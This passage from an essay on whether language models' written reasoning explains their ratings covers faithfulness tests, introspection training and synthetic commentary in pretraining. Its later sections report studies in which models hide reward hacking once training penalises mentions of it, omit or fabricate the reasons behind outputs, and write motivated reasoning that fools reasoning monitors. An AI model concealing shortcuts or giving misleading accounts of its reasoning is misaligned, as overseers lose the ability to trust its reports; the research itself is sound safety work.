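The models in this study are old by current standards, and they gave the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced it. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether writing the reasons first helps. They had five small models compare summaries in three ways: judging directly, considering four criteria first, or writing notes with quotations and then scoring from those notes alone. After the researchers corrected a false label, the models changed their verdict 76–85% of the time when judging directly, 76–82% when considering criteria first, and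 only 5–22% when scoring from fixed notes.

Asking for reasons first made little difference unless the scores had to come from the notes. When the researchers padded a summary with redundant text, models were easier to sway if they considered criteria first than if they judged directly. Fixed notes also led models to declare many more ties. This may explain part of the notes' success, because most of the tests compared two paraphrases with the same content.

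The prompt for scoring from notes still contained the summaries and their labels, so only the instruction prevented a model from using them. A stricter procedure would send only the notes to a fresh copy of the model. The rating would then have to depend on the notes, although a label could still have influenced their content.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A cue test can show that commentary omits an influence, but not whether the commentary itself affected the rating. To find out, a researcher can edit it before the model gives its rating:

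1. Have the model write its commentary on the ferry passage and then a rating.
2. Return the passage and the first sentence of the commentary to the model, and ask for a rating immediately.
3. Return the full commentary with one change, such as "The pacing drags" for "The pacing is assured", and ask for a rating again.
4. Repeat each step many times, and compare the ratings with those that follow the original commentary.

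If the model still gives a 5 after reading only the first sentence, the rest of the paragraph was probably unnecessary. If changing the remark about pacing lowers the rating to 4, the model was using that part of the commentary.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced tests of this kind in 2023. They cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. In one example, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" did not stop a model from giving 12 as the square root of 144. They also found that a medium-sized model depended on its reasoning more than smaller and larger models from the same family did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined this pattern in other models and argued that the measure may largely reflect accuracy. A model that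 can answer immediately depends less on its written steps, which does not necessarily mean its explanation is misleading.

*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) uses a recent version of the test that replaces one step at a time with a plausible alternative. It counts a step as faithful if the final answer changes, and scores the reasoning by its share of faithful steps. This is too strict for commentary on a story, because if a model has four good reasons for giving the passage a 5, removing any one of them may leave the rating unchanged even though all four contributed. A change in the rating can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited step may be so unlike the model's usual writing that the model behaves erratically.

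They also distinguish *causal* reasoning, which affects the answer, from *faithful* reasoning, which must include everything important that affected it. The gulls paragraph could pass the editing test but fail the cue test if a hostile remark about pacing lowered the rating by one point while the prize line still raised it by two.

Another test is to ask the model to explain its output afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert a thought into a model's private reasoning that leads it to omit an item from a list, then ask why the item is missing. They classify the reply as disclosing the thought's influence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. As the title indicates, the models tended not to disclose the influence. The researchers know the true cause in advance, which makes the design similar to the experiment in which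 people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected.

An easier check is to compare the opinion in the commentary with the rating. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) scores the stance in a model's reasoning and the stance in its final answer on the same seven-point scale. If commentary that reads like a 3 ends in a 5, something else probably raised the rating. A match is much weaker evidence, since the prize could have made both more favorable.

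### Deleting part of the passage

Writers mainly want to know what will happen if they revise the text. The *deletion test* changes something the commentary praises or criticises, then checks whether the rating changes as the commentary implies. Nisbett and Wilson did much the same with readers of *Rabbit, Run*. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, applies this logic to reasoning in general, where the test is to change the factor the reasoning presents as decisive and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

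For the ferry passage, a researcher first lists what the commentary praises and criticises, then plans edits to the passage and writes down whether each should raise or lower the rating. The edits should be small and leave the passage coherent. One should be trivial, to show how much the rating varies when nothing important changes. The model then comments on and rates each version in a separate conversation.

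In the invented results below, the model rates each version 40 times. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a difference of less than about 0.35 points between two averages could easily be due to chance.

| Version | Effect the commentary implies | Average rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the prize line | | 5.0 | |
| Piet goes to "get" a coffee, not "buy" one | None | 5.1 | +0.1 |
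| Piet searches for the old man and buys no coffee | Lower | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| An added sentence describes the harbour | Higher | 5.0 | 0 |
| A gull disappears, but the old man stays | Lower | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| The old man disappears, but all the gulls stay | None | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Nobody and nothing disappears | Lower | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Original, without the prize line | None | 3.0 | −2.0 |

The commentary includes praise for Piet's indifference and a request for a stronger sense of place, but changing either has no clear effect on the rating. It also includes praise for the old man's disappearance. Keeping him on the wall seems to make little difference, but only because the missing gull still provides a mystery. When neither disappears, the rating drops by more than a point. The commentary is therefore partly right about the disappearance and apparently wrong about the other two features, and it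 omits the prize, which affects the rating most.

Explanations of benefit decisions can have the same problem with overlapping reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that is ineligible for public housing because it has too much money and because it already owns a suitable home. A model correctly cites the family's assets as a reason for the refusal, but reducing those assets would not make the family eligible, since either fact is enough to disqualify it. Across 20 models, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason for a refusal. In 37% of these, changing everything the explanation cited would still have left the applicant ineligible.

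A researcher should delete likely reasons for a rating in combination as well as one at a time. Deleting only one can make a true reason look false, because another reason can keep the rating unchanged. Similarly, an author can act on an accurate comment and find that the score doesn't change.

The edits need checking too. In the version where nothing disappears, Piet still decides that "it" is none of his business, though "it" no longer refers to anything. Some of the fall to 3.8 may come from that odd sentence. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the deletion test to images, removing an object and checking whether the model's explanations mention it. In the paper's audit of 141 examples, the edits and their descriptions were correct in 87.9%. The paper also compares the full spread of answers, using the same halved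 sum of differences that can compare mixes of comments. This would catch an edit that splits the ratings between 3 and 7 but leaves the average at 5.

Model judges do not always respond to the evidence their verdicts are supposed to depend on. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took model answers to health questions and reversed the evidence for whether each answer met a given criterion. The judge's verdict should have reversed in all 493 pairs, but it did so in only 37.7% of them. Ambiguous criteria and faulty edits may account for some of the failures. But where the verdict did not depend on the evidence, an explanation that cited the evidence could not have been faithful, however sensible it sounded.

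A less demanding test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

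gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from the model that made the decision were also more useful than explanations from other models that had reached the same decision, even stronger ones. The models' explanations of their own decisions were therefore better than those of outsiders, which was mostly not true of Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

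Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Most of the tasks involved a short list of facts about a patient or an employee, so the gains may be smaller for explanations of why a story works.

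Someone choosing a model to judge texts will probably have to run these tests themselves. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report them differently from each other. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such results in its safety framework reports.

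### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. They say a faithful explanation must contain correct reasoning, affect the answer and include all the relevant causes. Besides hidden cues, they point to models that make an error in a written step and then continue as if the step were correct. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without noting the correction. The written steps do not lead to the answer, so some other computation must have produced it.

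They suspect that the problem is partly built into the technology. A language model may recognise a sum, calculate it and match it to similar examples all at once, whereas a written explanation presents one step after another and can describe only some of what happened. They acknowledge that much of their evidence about internal workings comes from smaller models, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

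"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" warns that people trust explanations that look like reasoning. It estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The paper accepts the use of written reasoning, which can improve answers and help experts check them, but argues that anyone who treats it as the cause of an answer should test that claim.

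*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that failing to mention a hint is not the same as being unfaithful. Equating the two assumes that everything a model computes could be laid out as a step-by-step story. The distinction is reasonable, and it applies to people too. Hanna left her grandfather out of her remarks about the ferry passage, but that doesn't make them false. Still, incomplete commentary may be good enough for suggesting revisions but not for auditing a judge.

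METR defends written reasoning on different grounds. It treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model cannot do the task without it. To test this, METR gave models mathematics problems they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. A model that then solved the problem had almost certainly used the clue.

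METR also measured whether models could work out each clue without writing anything first. In 21,272 runs with clues they could not work out that way, it found only three where a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned using a clue. This standard is looser than Chen and colleagues', because a model can meet it by showing its steps without acknowledging the clue. The models did not reliably acknowledge even the difficult clues.

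Another model could nevertheless detect the use of a clue from the reasoning 99.3% of the time, and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs without clues. The task was artificial, and its prompt pressed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues made a related argument for monitoring chains of thought, saying that models need them as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. They also warned that such monitoring may not remain possible.

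### Whether a rating needs any reasoning

METR's argument resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of mental multiplication, in which people can report the intermediate results because they have to keep them in mind. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to carry intermediate results forward in the text it writes, where an observer can read them.

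The comparison fails in three ways. First, Hanna has short-term memory whether or not she speaks, so researchers can compare her with someone reading silently. A model's written text is part of its working memory, so removing the text may remove the thinking they want to study.

Second, new thoughts push old ones out of Hanna's short-term memory, but a model can draw on the whole prompt each time it produces a word. The prize line can therefore affect the rating without appearing in the commentary. Difficult reasoning may have to pass through the text, but other influences on the verdict don't have to.

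Third, the words in a scratchpad may not mean what they appear to mean. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped trained models solve problems they had previously failed. Text can therefore help a model even when a reader can learn nothing from it. Training can also change what can be learned from a model's written reasoning, so results from one model may not hold for its successor.

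Giving a rating from 1 to 7 is probably more like recognising a word than multiplying two numbers. METR expects simple behaviour, such as favouring certain groups when reviewing job applications, to leave little trace in written reasoning. A preference for prize-winning stories could also leave little trace.

Experiments on model judges suggest that many ratings do not need written reasoning. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), models scored answers more accurately without it in 30 of 40 comparisons. Each score was an average of all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than the single most likely score. The paper suggests that writing one line of reasoning commits a model to one view and discards its uncertainty. A model that found a 4 and a 6 about equally likely for the ferry passage might settle on the 6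 because the first sentence of its reasoning happened to be favorable, which would be a form of reactivity.

Reasoning helps in other cases. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen 3 models scored 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without it on a multilingual test of judging. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made a weaker model's judgements much less consistent on difficult comparisons, but some of the strongest models stayed stable or improved slightly.

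Differences in the kind of judgement may explain much of this disagreement. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helps when a judge has to check something, such as the steps of a proof or a piece of code. It adds little when the better answer is obvious, and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. A judge probably needs to check details to notice that a character's age changes between chapters, but not to decide whether Piet's coffee is funny.

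A developer can test whether the model needs the commentary to reach its verdict by asking for some ratings immediately and others after commentary. If the two sets match, the model doesn't need it, so METR's argument gives no reason to trust the commentary. The commentary might still have influenced the rating when the model wrote it, so the tests that alter the reasoning are also necessary.

### Training a model to report its own priorities

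Researchers can ask a model directly what influenced it, rather than wait for it to mention this, and check the answer against its choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character gave five attributes, such as ceiling height or natural light, random weights from −100 to 100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

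They then asked the models to make new choices and used these to work out how much weight the models gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report the weights. The reported and actual weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the models without this training could not guess the weights, with correlations of .10 and −.01. Because the weights were random, the trained models could not have relied on common beliefs about what makes a good flat.

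Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The training also made the models more accurate at reporting their priorities for 100 new characters, for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences. Those correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70.

This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants models to explain their ratings, because Plunkett and colleagues checked the explanations against behaviour instead of judging how convincing they sounded. They compare the trained models with the people in Morris and colleagues' study, whose reports of how they chose homes correlated .80 with their choices. The comparison is rough because Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated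 theirs across the weights for all the characters.

The researchers also do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer high ceilings may have taught it only to describe itself as preferring them. For the new characters, a model could have drawn on general knowledge, such as what Jean Valjean would want from a breakfast cereal. The researchers compared the models' reports before and after training, but not with guesses by an outsider who had the same knowledge.

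To apply the method to texts, a developer would need a list of qualities and a measure of how much each one affects the model's ratings. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measures this for 87 qualities of chatbot answers. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer could ask each model how much weight it gives each quality and compare its answers with these measurements.

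A model given written criteria may not weigh them as intended. In the same study, a prompt listing six important qualities made Qwen3.5-4B agree more often with the reference judgements, but moved its weighting of those qualities slightly further from what the researchers wanted.

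## Training models on synthetic commentary

Changing a model's training text might change how it judges when written criteria don't, because a model picks up habits of judgement from the text it learns to predict. But few documents record what their writers or readers were thinking, so a developer who wants those thoughts in the training text has to add them.

### Paying people for their thoughts

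In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 for the first ten stories annotated with their writers' thoughts, and another $1 million for a hundred more. The stories were to be text adventures, in which one person types what a character does and another, the dungeon master, narrates what happens next. The dungeon master would also write down the thoughts behind each passage. A model trained on these stories would write its thoughts before its narration, and researchers could alter a thought to see whether the story changed.

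In the online discussion of the project, one commenter suggested paying people to comment on existing books, which would be cheaper than having them write new stories. Another replied that the project needed thoughts that had occurred to the writer while writing and shaped the next passage. Someone annotating a finished book could only guess at those. The guesses would still differ from real thoughts even if readers could not tell them apart.

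This objection is about writers' thoughts, but a reader can have genuine thoughts about a book that already exists, as Hanna did about the ferry passage. The suggestion therefore suits evaluative commentary quite well.

A third commenter pointed out that real thoughts are often not verbal. The project's format required different brackets for different kinds of thought, and the commenter also found that choosing them interrupted the writing. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, the format turned a request for passing thoughts into a Level 3 report.

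The project does not seem to have produced a dataset that later researchers built on. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model would write out useful reasoning after seeing a few worked examples. This made it much cheaper to have a model write the thoughts, and most later projects did so.

### Thoughts written by models

In *ToW* ("thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) added explanations before individual words. In one example, a man meets a film director at noon for a two-hour lunch, and there is no flight after 2 pm. A thought inserted before "2 pm" explains that the time follows from adding two hours to noon.

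To produce these thoughts, GPT-4o read the text up to a chosen word, guessed the word and gave its reasoning. A smaller model compared the guess with the real word. If the guess was right or close, a shortened version of the reasoning went into the text. Otherwise, only the label "unpredictable" went in. The researchers added 73,030 of these annotations to 6,000 documents and trained five small models on the result. On average, the models scored 2.7 to 9.0 percentage points higher on reasoning tests than the same models trained on the plain documents.

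Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, prompted a model to simulate an expert's in-depth thinking about each document and placed the resulting long thought after the text. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained with added thoughts averaged 43.9 on five tests, compared with 26.2 for the model trained without them, although it had seen only about a third as many documents. They estimated that the thoughts made training three times as data-efficient.

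Some of this gain may have come from knowledge that the model writing the thoughts already had, since it had been through far more training than the models that learned from them. But in a later experiment, thoughts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters led to better results than thoughts from one with 7 billion on six of eight tests, and worse results on only one. This is weak evidence that the thoughts don't need to resemble an expert's, because the larger model would presumably imitate an expert better.

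*REER-PT* is more selective about where it adds thoughts. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a model finds a text to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method has four main steps:

1. Rank a document's sentences by perplexity, and consider the hardest first.
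2. Discard sentences that nobody could infer from the earlier text, such as those that introduce an arbitrary name or date. Keep about one sentence per thousand tokens.
3. Have a model write several notes explaining how each remaining sentence follows from the text before it, without giving the sentence away.
4. Rewrite the notes piece by piece, keeping the changes that most reduce the perplexity of the text that follows. If even the best note doesn't reduce it, add nothing.

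Placing the notes before passages lowered the passages' perplexity from 24.8 to 20.5. The first drafts of the notes accounted for about two thirds of that reduction. The researchers then trained two models with 680 million parameters, one on the plain text and one on the annotated text. The model trained on annotated text scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, but 1.8 to 2.7 points lower on three programming tests. It seems to have learned to mix explanations into its programs from notes in the middle of code. The smaller gains are uncertain because the researchers trained only one model of each kind and the annotated text contained about 19 billion more tokens.

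The notes below are invented to show what each method might add to the ferry passage if it were part of a longer story.

| Method | What the writer of the thought sees | Typical length | Possible note |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToW* | The text before one word | 14 tokens | Before "ten": "A number of gulls, probably still eleven." |
| *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* | The document, up to 2,000 tokens | Up to 8,000 tokens | After the story: "The narrator mentions the old man only once he has gone. Why hold him back? Let me go through it again …" |
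| *REER-PT* | The text before and after the note | 500–1,000 words | Before Piet's decision: "The passage has shown a man who counts things to pass the time. He notices changes without acting on them …" |

### Whether anyone measured resemblance

None of these three projects compared its generated thoughts with human ones. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as an approximation of what people think when deciding what to say, but they also argue that machines should be slower and more deliberate than people. They checked 200 annotations by hand, but only for whether each thought explained the next word, not whether a person would have had it. By that standard, the automatic check had wrongly accepted about a quarter of the examples.

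Wang and colleagues say that their synthetic thoughts mirror how people learn, but they tested only the trained models' performance. *REER-PT* avoids the first person because textbook-style notes fit better into ordinary documents.

*REER-PT* builds on *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), which tried to recover "human-like deep reasoning" from good texts, some written by people. That paper also used perplexity to choose among possible thoughts. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) extends the idea to software, reconstructing the plans and actions that might have produced a finished program.

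These projects assume that enough of the thinking behind a text can be inferred from the text. That may be true of a calculation, where there are few ways to reach the answer. It is much less likely for a story, because the same sentence could come from a careful plan, a memory or a deadline. Low perplexity shows that a thought fits what came next, but many other thoughts could fit equally well.

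### Commentary that judges

The methods above explain texts without judging them. The clearest example from 2026 of moral commentary in training text comes from Minder and colleagues, who inserted reflections expressing values from a constitution.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, from researchers at Meta, uses a stronger model to help train a small one to continue documents. The stronger model judges the small model's continuations, the original text and a rewritten version for quality, safety and factual accuracy, and the small model learns from those judged best. This gave relative improvements of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety over ordinary training. In another part of the project, a model critiques its own finished text and then writes a verdict on it.

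Little of this judgement comes directly from readers. To train one of the judges, the researchers had a model spoil good passages and taught the judge to prefer the originals. They instructed the judge to choose the more coherent continuation, and to consider accuracy and other qualities only if both were coherent. These are sensible ways to avoid bad text, but a model wouldn't learn from them whether people find Piet's coffee funny.

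### Two aims

Commentary can improve a model's skill without resembling anyone's thoughts. For example, a note about adding two hours to noon could help a model learn arithmetic even if no reader has ever thought it. Developers can measure the improvement on problems with known answers.

Commentary meant to teach a model human values or tastes must at least resemble people's own commentary in its judgments, though it doesn't need Hanna's pauses or her "Huh". If most readers find Piet's indifference funny and the commentary treats it as a moral failing, the model will learn something false about readers.

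Minder and colleagues' aim falls in between. Their commentary has to match the constitution rather than what readers think, so it is evidence of what the developers chose, not of what people value.

Methods designed for skill can also discard what a model would need to learn about taste. Hanna's question about the old man records a real moment of confusion, but it does little to predict that Piet will go and buy a coffee. *REER-PT* would probably reject it in favour of a note about Piet's detachment that perhaps nobody in the study thought of. That choice is reasonable for teaching skill, but a model learning taste would get an explanation of the plot instead of a reader's reaction.

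### Three risks for commentary about taste

None of the studies above tested how training on synthetic commentary affects a model's understanding of readers. The table separates what researchers have measured from the effects that seem likely.

| Risk | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Excess coherence | Synthetic remarks follow their context more closely than people's do | A model trained on them will expect readers to be more orderly than they are |
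| Lost disagreement | Models' answers vary less than people's | A model trained on them will underestimate how much readers differ |
| Learned justification | Models often explain a verdict without mentioning what influenced it | Comments written to fit a rating will strengthen the habit |

*REER-PT* reports perplexity measurements that bear on **excess coherence**. Adding the notes reduced the perplexity of the original text only from 18.7 to 17.7, but the perplexity of the whole corpus, including the notes, fell to 11.4. The paper suggests that this larger drop may be partly because the notes are more fluent and predictable than the source. If every token counts equally and the notes make up 19 of the corpus's 42 billion tokens, the notes alone would have a perplexity of about 7. A human reader's comments are unlikely to be that predictable, judging by how the students in Borchers and colleagues'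 study spoke.

Adding a thought to every document makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues found that thoughts for documents classed as requiring advanced reasoning were only about 50% longer than thoughts for documents classed as requiring none. Real readers often have nothing to say about a simple text, but a model whose training data always includes a thought isn't trained to predict the absence of one.

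**Disagreement** among readers can disappear from the training data when a developer generates only one comment per text. Suppose 11 of 20 readers laugh at the coffee, six worry about the old man and three are bored. A model trained on all 20 protocols can learn roughly those proportions. If the developer instead generates one likely comment for this passage and for each similar one, the model will learn that everyone laughs.

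Filtering can have the same effect. To prepare examples for its safety judge, the Meta team had a model assess each passage eight times and kept only the passages on which all eight assessments agreed. If each assessment is independent and has a probability *p* of being "safe", the chance of keeping a passage is:

P(keep) = p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

A passage that the model calls safe 99% of the time has a 92% chance of passing the filter. At 90% the chance is 43%, and at 70% it is 6%. The filter gives the judge clean examples, as intended, but a similar filter on reactions to stories would remove most of the passages that divide readers.

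The evidence on **learned justification** comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo discusses research on motivated reasoning, or finding arguments for a conclusion one already favours. Schoen says that as a model's incentives drift further from its stated values, it writes more motivated reasoning and gets better at fooling a system that monitors its reasoning.

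This research doesn't show that synthetic commentary has the same effect, because learning to predict comments is a different process. The concern is that comments written backward from a rating always contain a suitable reason. A model trained on millions of them will get a convincing case for every rating and almost no examples of readers who can't explain theirs. Human data reduces this risk most if it consists of remarks made during reading, not answers to "Why did you give it a 5?"

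Schoen also argues that messy reasoning can be a better sign than elegant reasoning, because it suggests that training has put less pressure on the model to write reasoning that looks good. Training on polished commentary would make this sign harder to interpret, since a model might write tidily just because it had read tidy commentary.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

After training a model on commentary, a developer might want to improve the reasoning the model writes for itself. In October 2026 Google published an estimate of what happens when training puts direct pressure on such reasoning. The estimate concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

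Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

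If those signs are a reliable guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is much smaller than the 61% drop in hacking vocabulary, perhaps because the model still mentioned its shortcuts but more briefly or in other words. Someone who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

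In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The direct pressure therefore probably caused the change in what the model wrote, although two runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

A developer could easily cause the same problem in a model that judges stories. Suppose the model sometimes writes, "This won a prize, so I'll be generous," and the developer penalises such remarks. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the prize, or by still giving the story a higher rating because of the prize but not mentioning it. The second may be easier to learn, and the commentary would then look fairer but reveal less about how the model reached its ratings.

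### Design choices

A developer who wants to teach a model about readers' values or tastes should start with **human anchor data**, which are real protocols that the synthetic commentary should resemble. Without them, the developer cannot distinguish a note that is useful from one that faithfully imitates a reader. None of the three methods for adding thoughts had such data. The anchor can be small. If 20 readers each comment on 20 texts, they produce 400 protocols, which are enough to guide and check a generator. They could not replace one at the scale of Minder and colleagues, who added reflections to roughly 50 million documents.

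The commenter who suggested annotating existing books also said that the benefit of fine-tuning usually grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, going from 100 protocols to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Developers could start with a few hundred short examples and measure the benefit before paying for more.

The training text should also include records of silence and disagreement. The closest evidence on silence comes from *ToW*, which labels the next word "unpredictable" when the earlier text doesn't determine it. For one of the models tested, training improved performance on tests of false statements only when the data included these labels. An unpredictable word is not the same as a reader having nothing to say, but the result shows that a model can benefit from seeing where an explanation is missing.

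To preserve disagreement, developers can attach different readers' comments to different copies of a text, in the proportions found among real readers. Before using a filter, they should also check how many divisive texts it removes.

Provenance labels should record who or what wrote each comment, how much of the text the writer had seen and whether the writer knew the rating. They should also mark where the comment begins and ends, as *REER-PT* does for its notes. The same commenter's team had tried this with titles and web addresses, inserting them at random points and enclosing them in special markers. A model trained that way can produce the extra information when asked, and developers can stop it from doing so by blocking the opening marker.

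The labels matter because models copy the position of comments as well as their content. Xu and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes repeated the same thought throughout an answer, or wrote one after giving the answer. Labels won't prevent every such error, as *REER-PT*'s programming results show. So code is probably best left unannotated unless a separate test supports annotating it.

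**Held-out human tests** use readers and texts that played no part in training or tuning. A better score in mathematics can't show that a model has learned what people enjoy. The test should compare the model's predictions with real readers' comments and ratings, including how much those readers disagree. Four training conditions would help to show where any improvement came from:

| Training text | What it helps to show |
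|---|---|
| Plain text | What the model learns without commentary |
| Text with synthetic commentary | Whether adding the commentary helps |
| The same synthetic comments attached to the wrong texts | Whether the benefit depends on the comments fitting the text |
| Text with human commentary | How much is lost by using synthetic comments |

All four models should train on the same number of tokens, with extra plain text to make up any difference. The last condition will usually have to be small, so a fair comparison needs an equally small set of synthetic comments. If comments paired with the wrong texts help as much as correctly paired ones, the model may have learned a style of writing and nothing about how readers respond.

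Finally, developers should **not reward how thoughts read**. Google's result is the most direct evidence for this rule, but developers can break it by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported mistakenly exposing about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system in training. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. It shows that developers need automatic checks on what the reward system can see, though it doesn't show that the models' reasoning became less faithful.

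Hiding the reasoning from the reward system may not be enough either. In simple experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output also removed the mention from its reasoning, though the reasoning was not penalised. A developer who rewards only the final review of a story could therefore still change the commentary before it. The safest course is to repeat the cue and deletion tests after every round of training, even when the reward system never had access to the reasoning.
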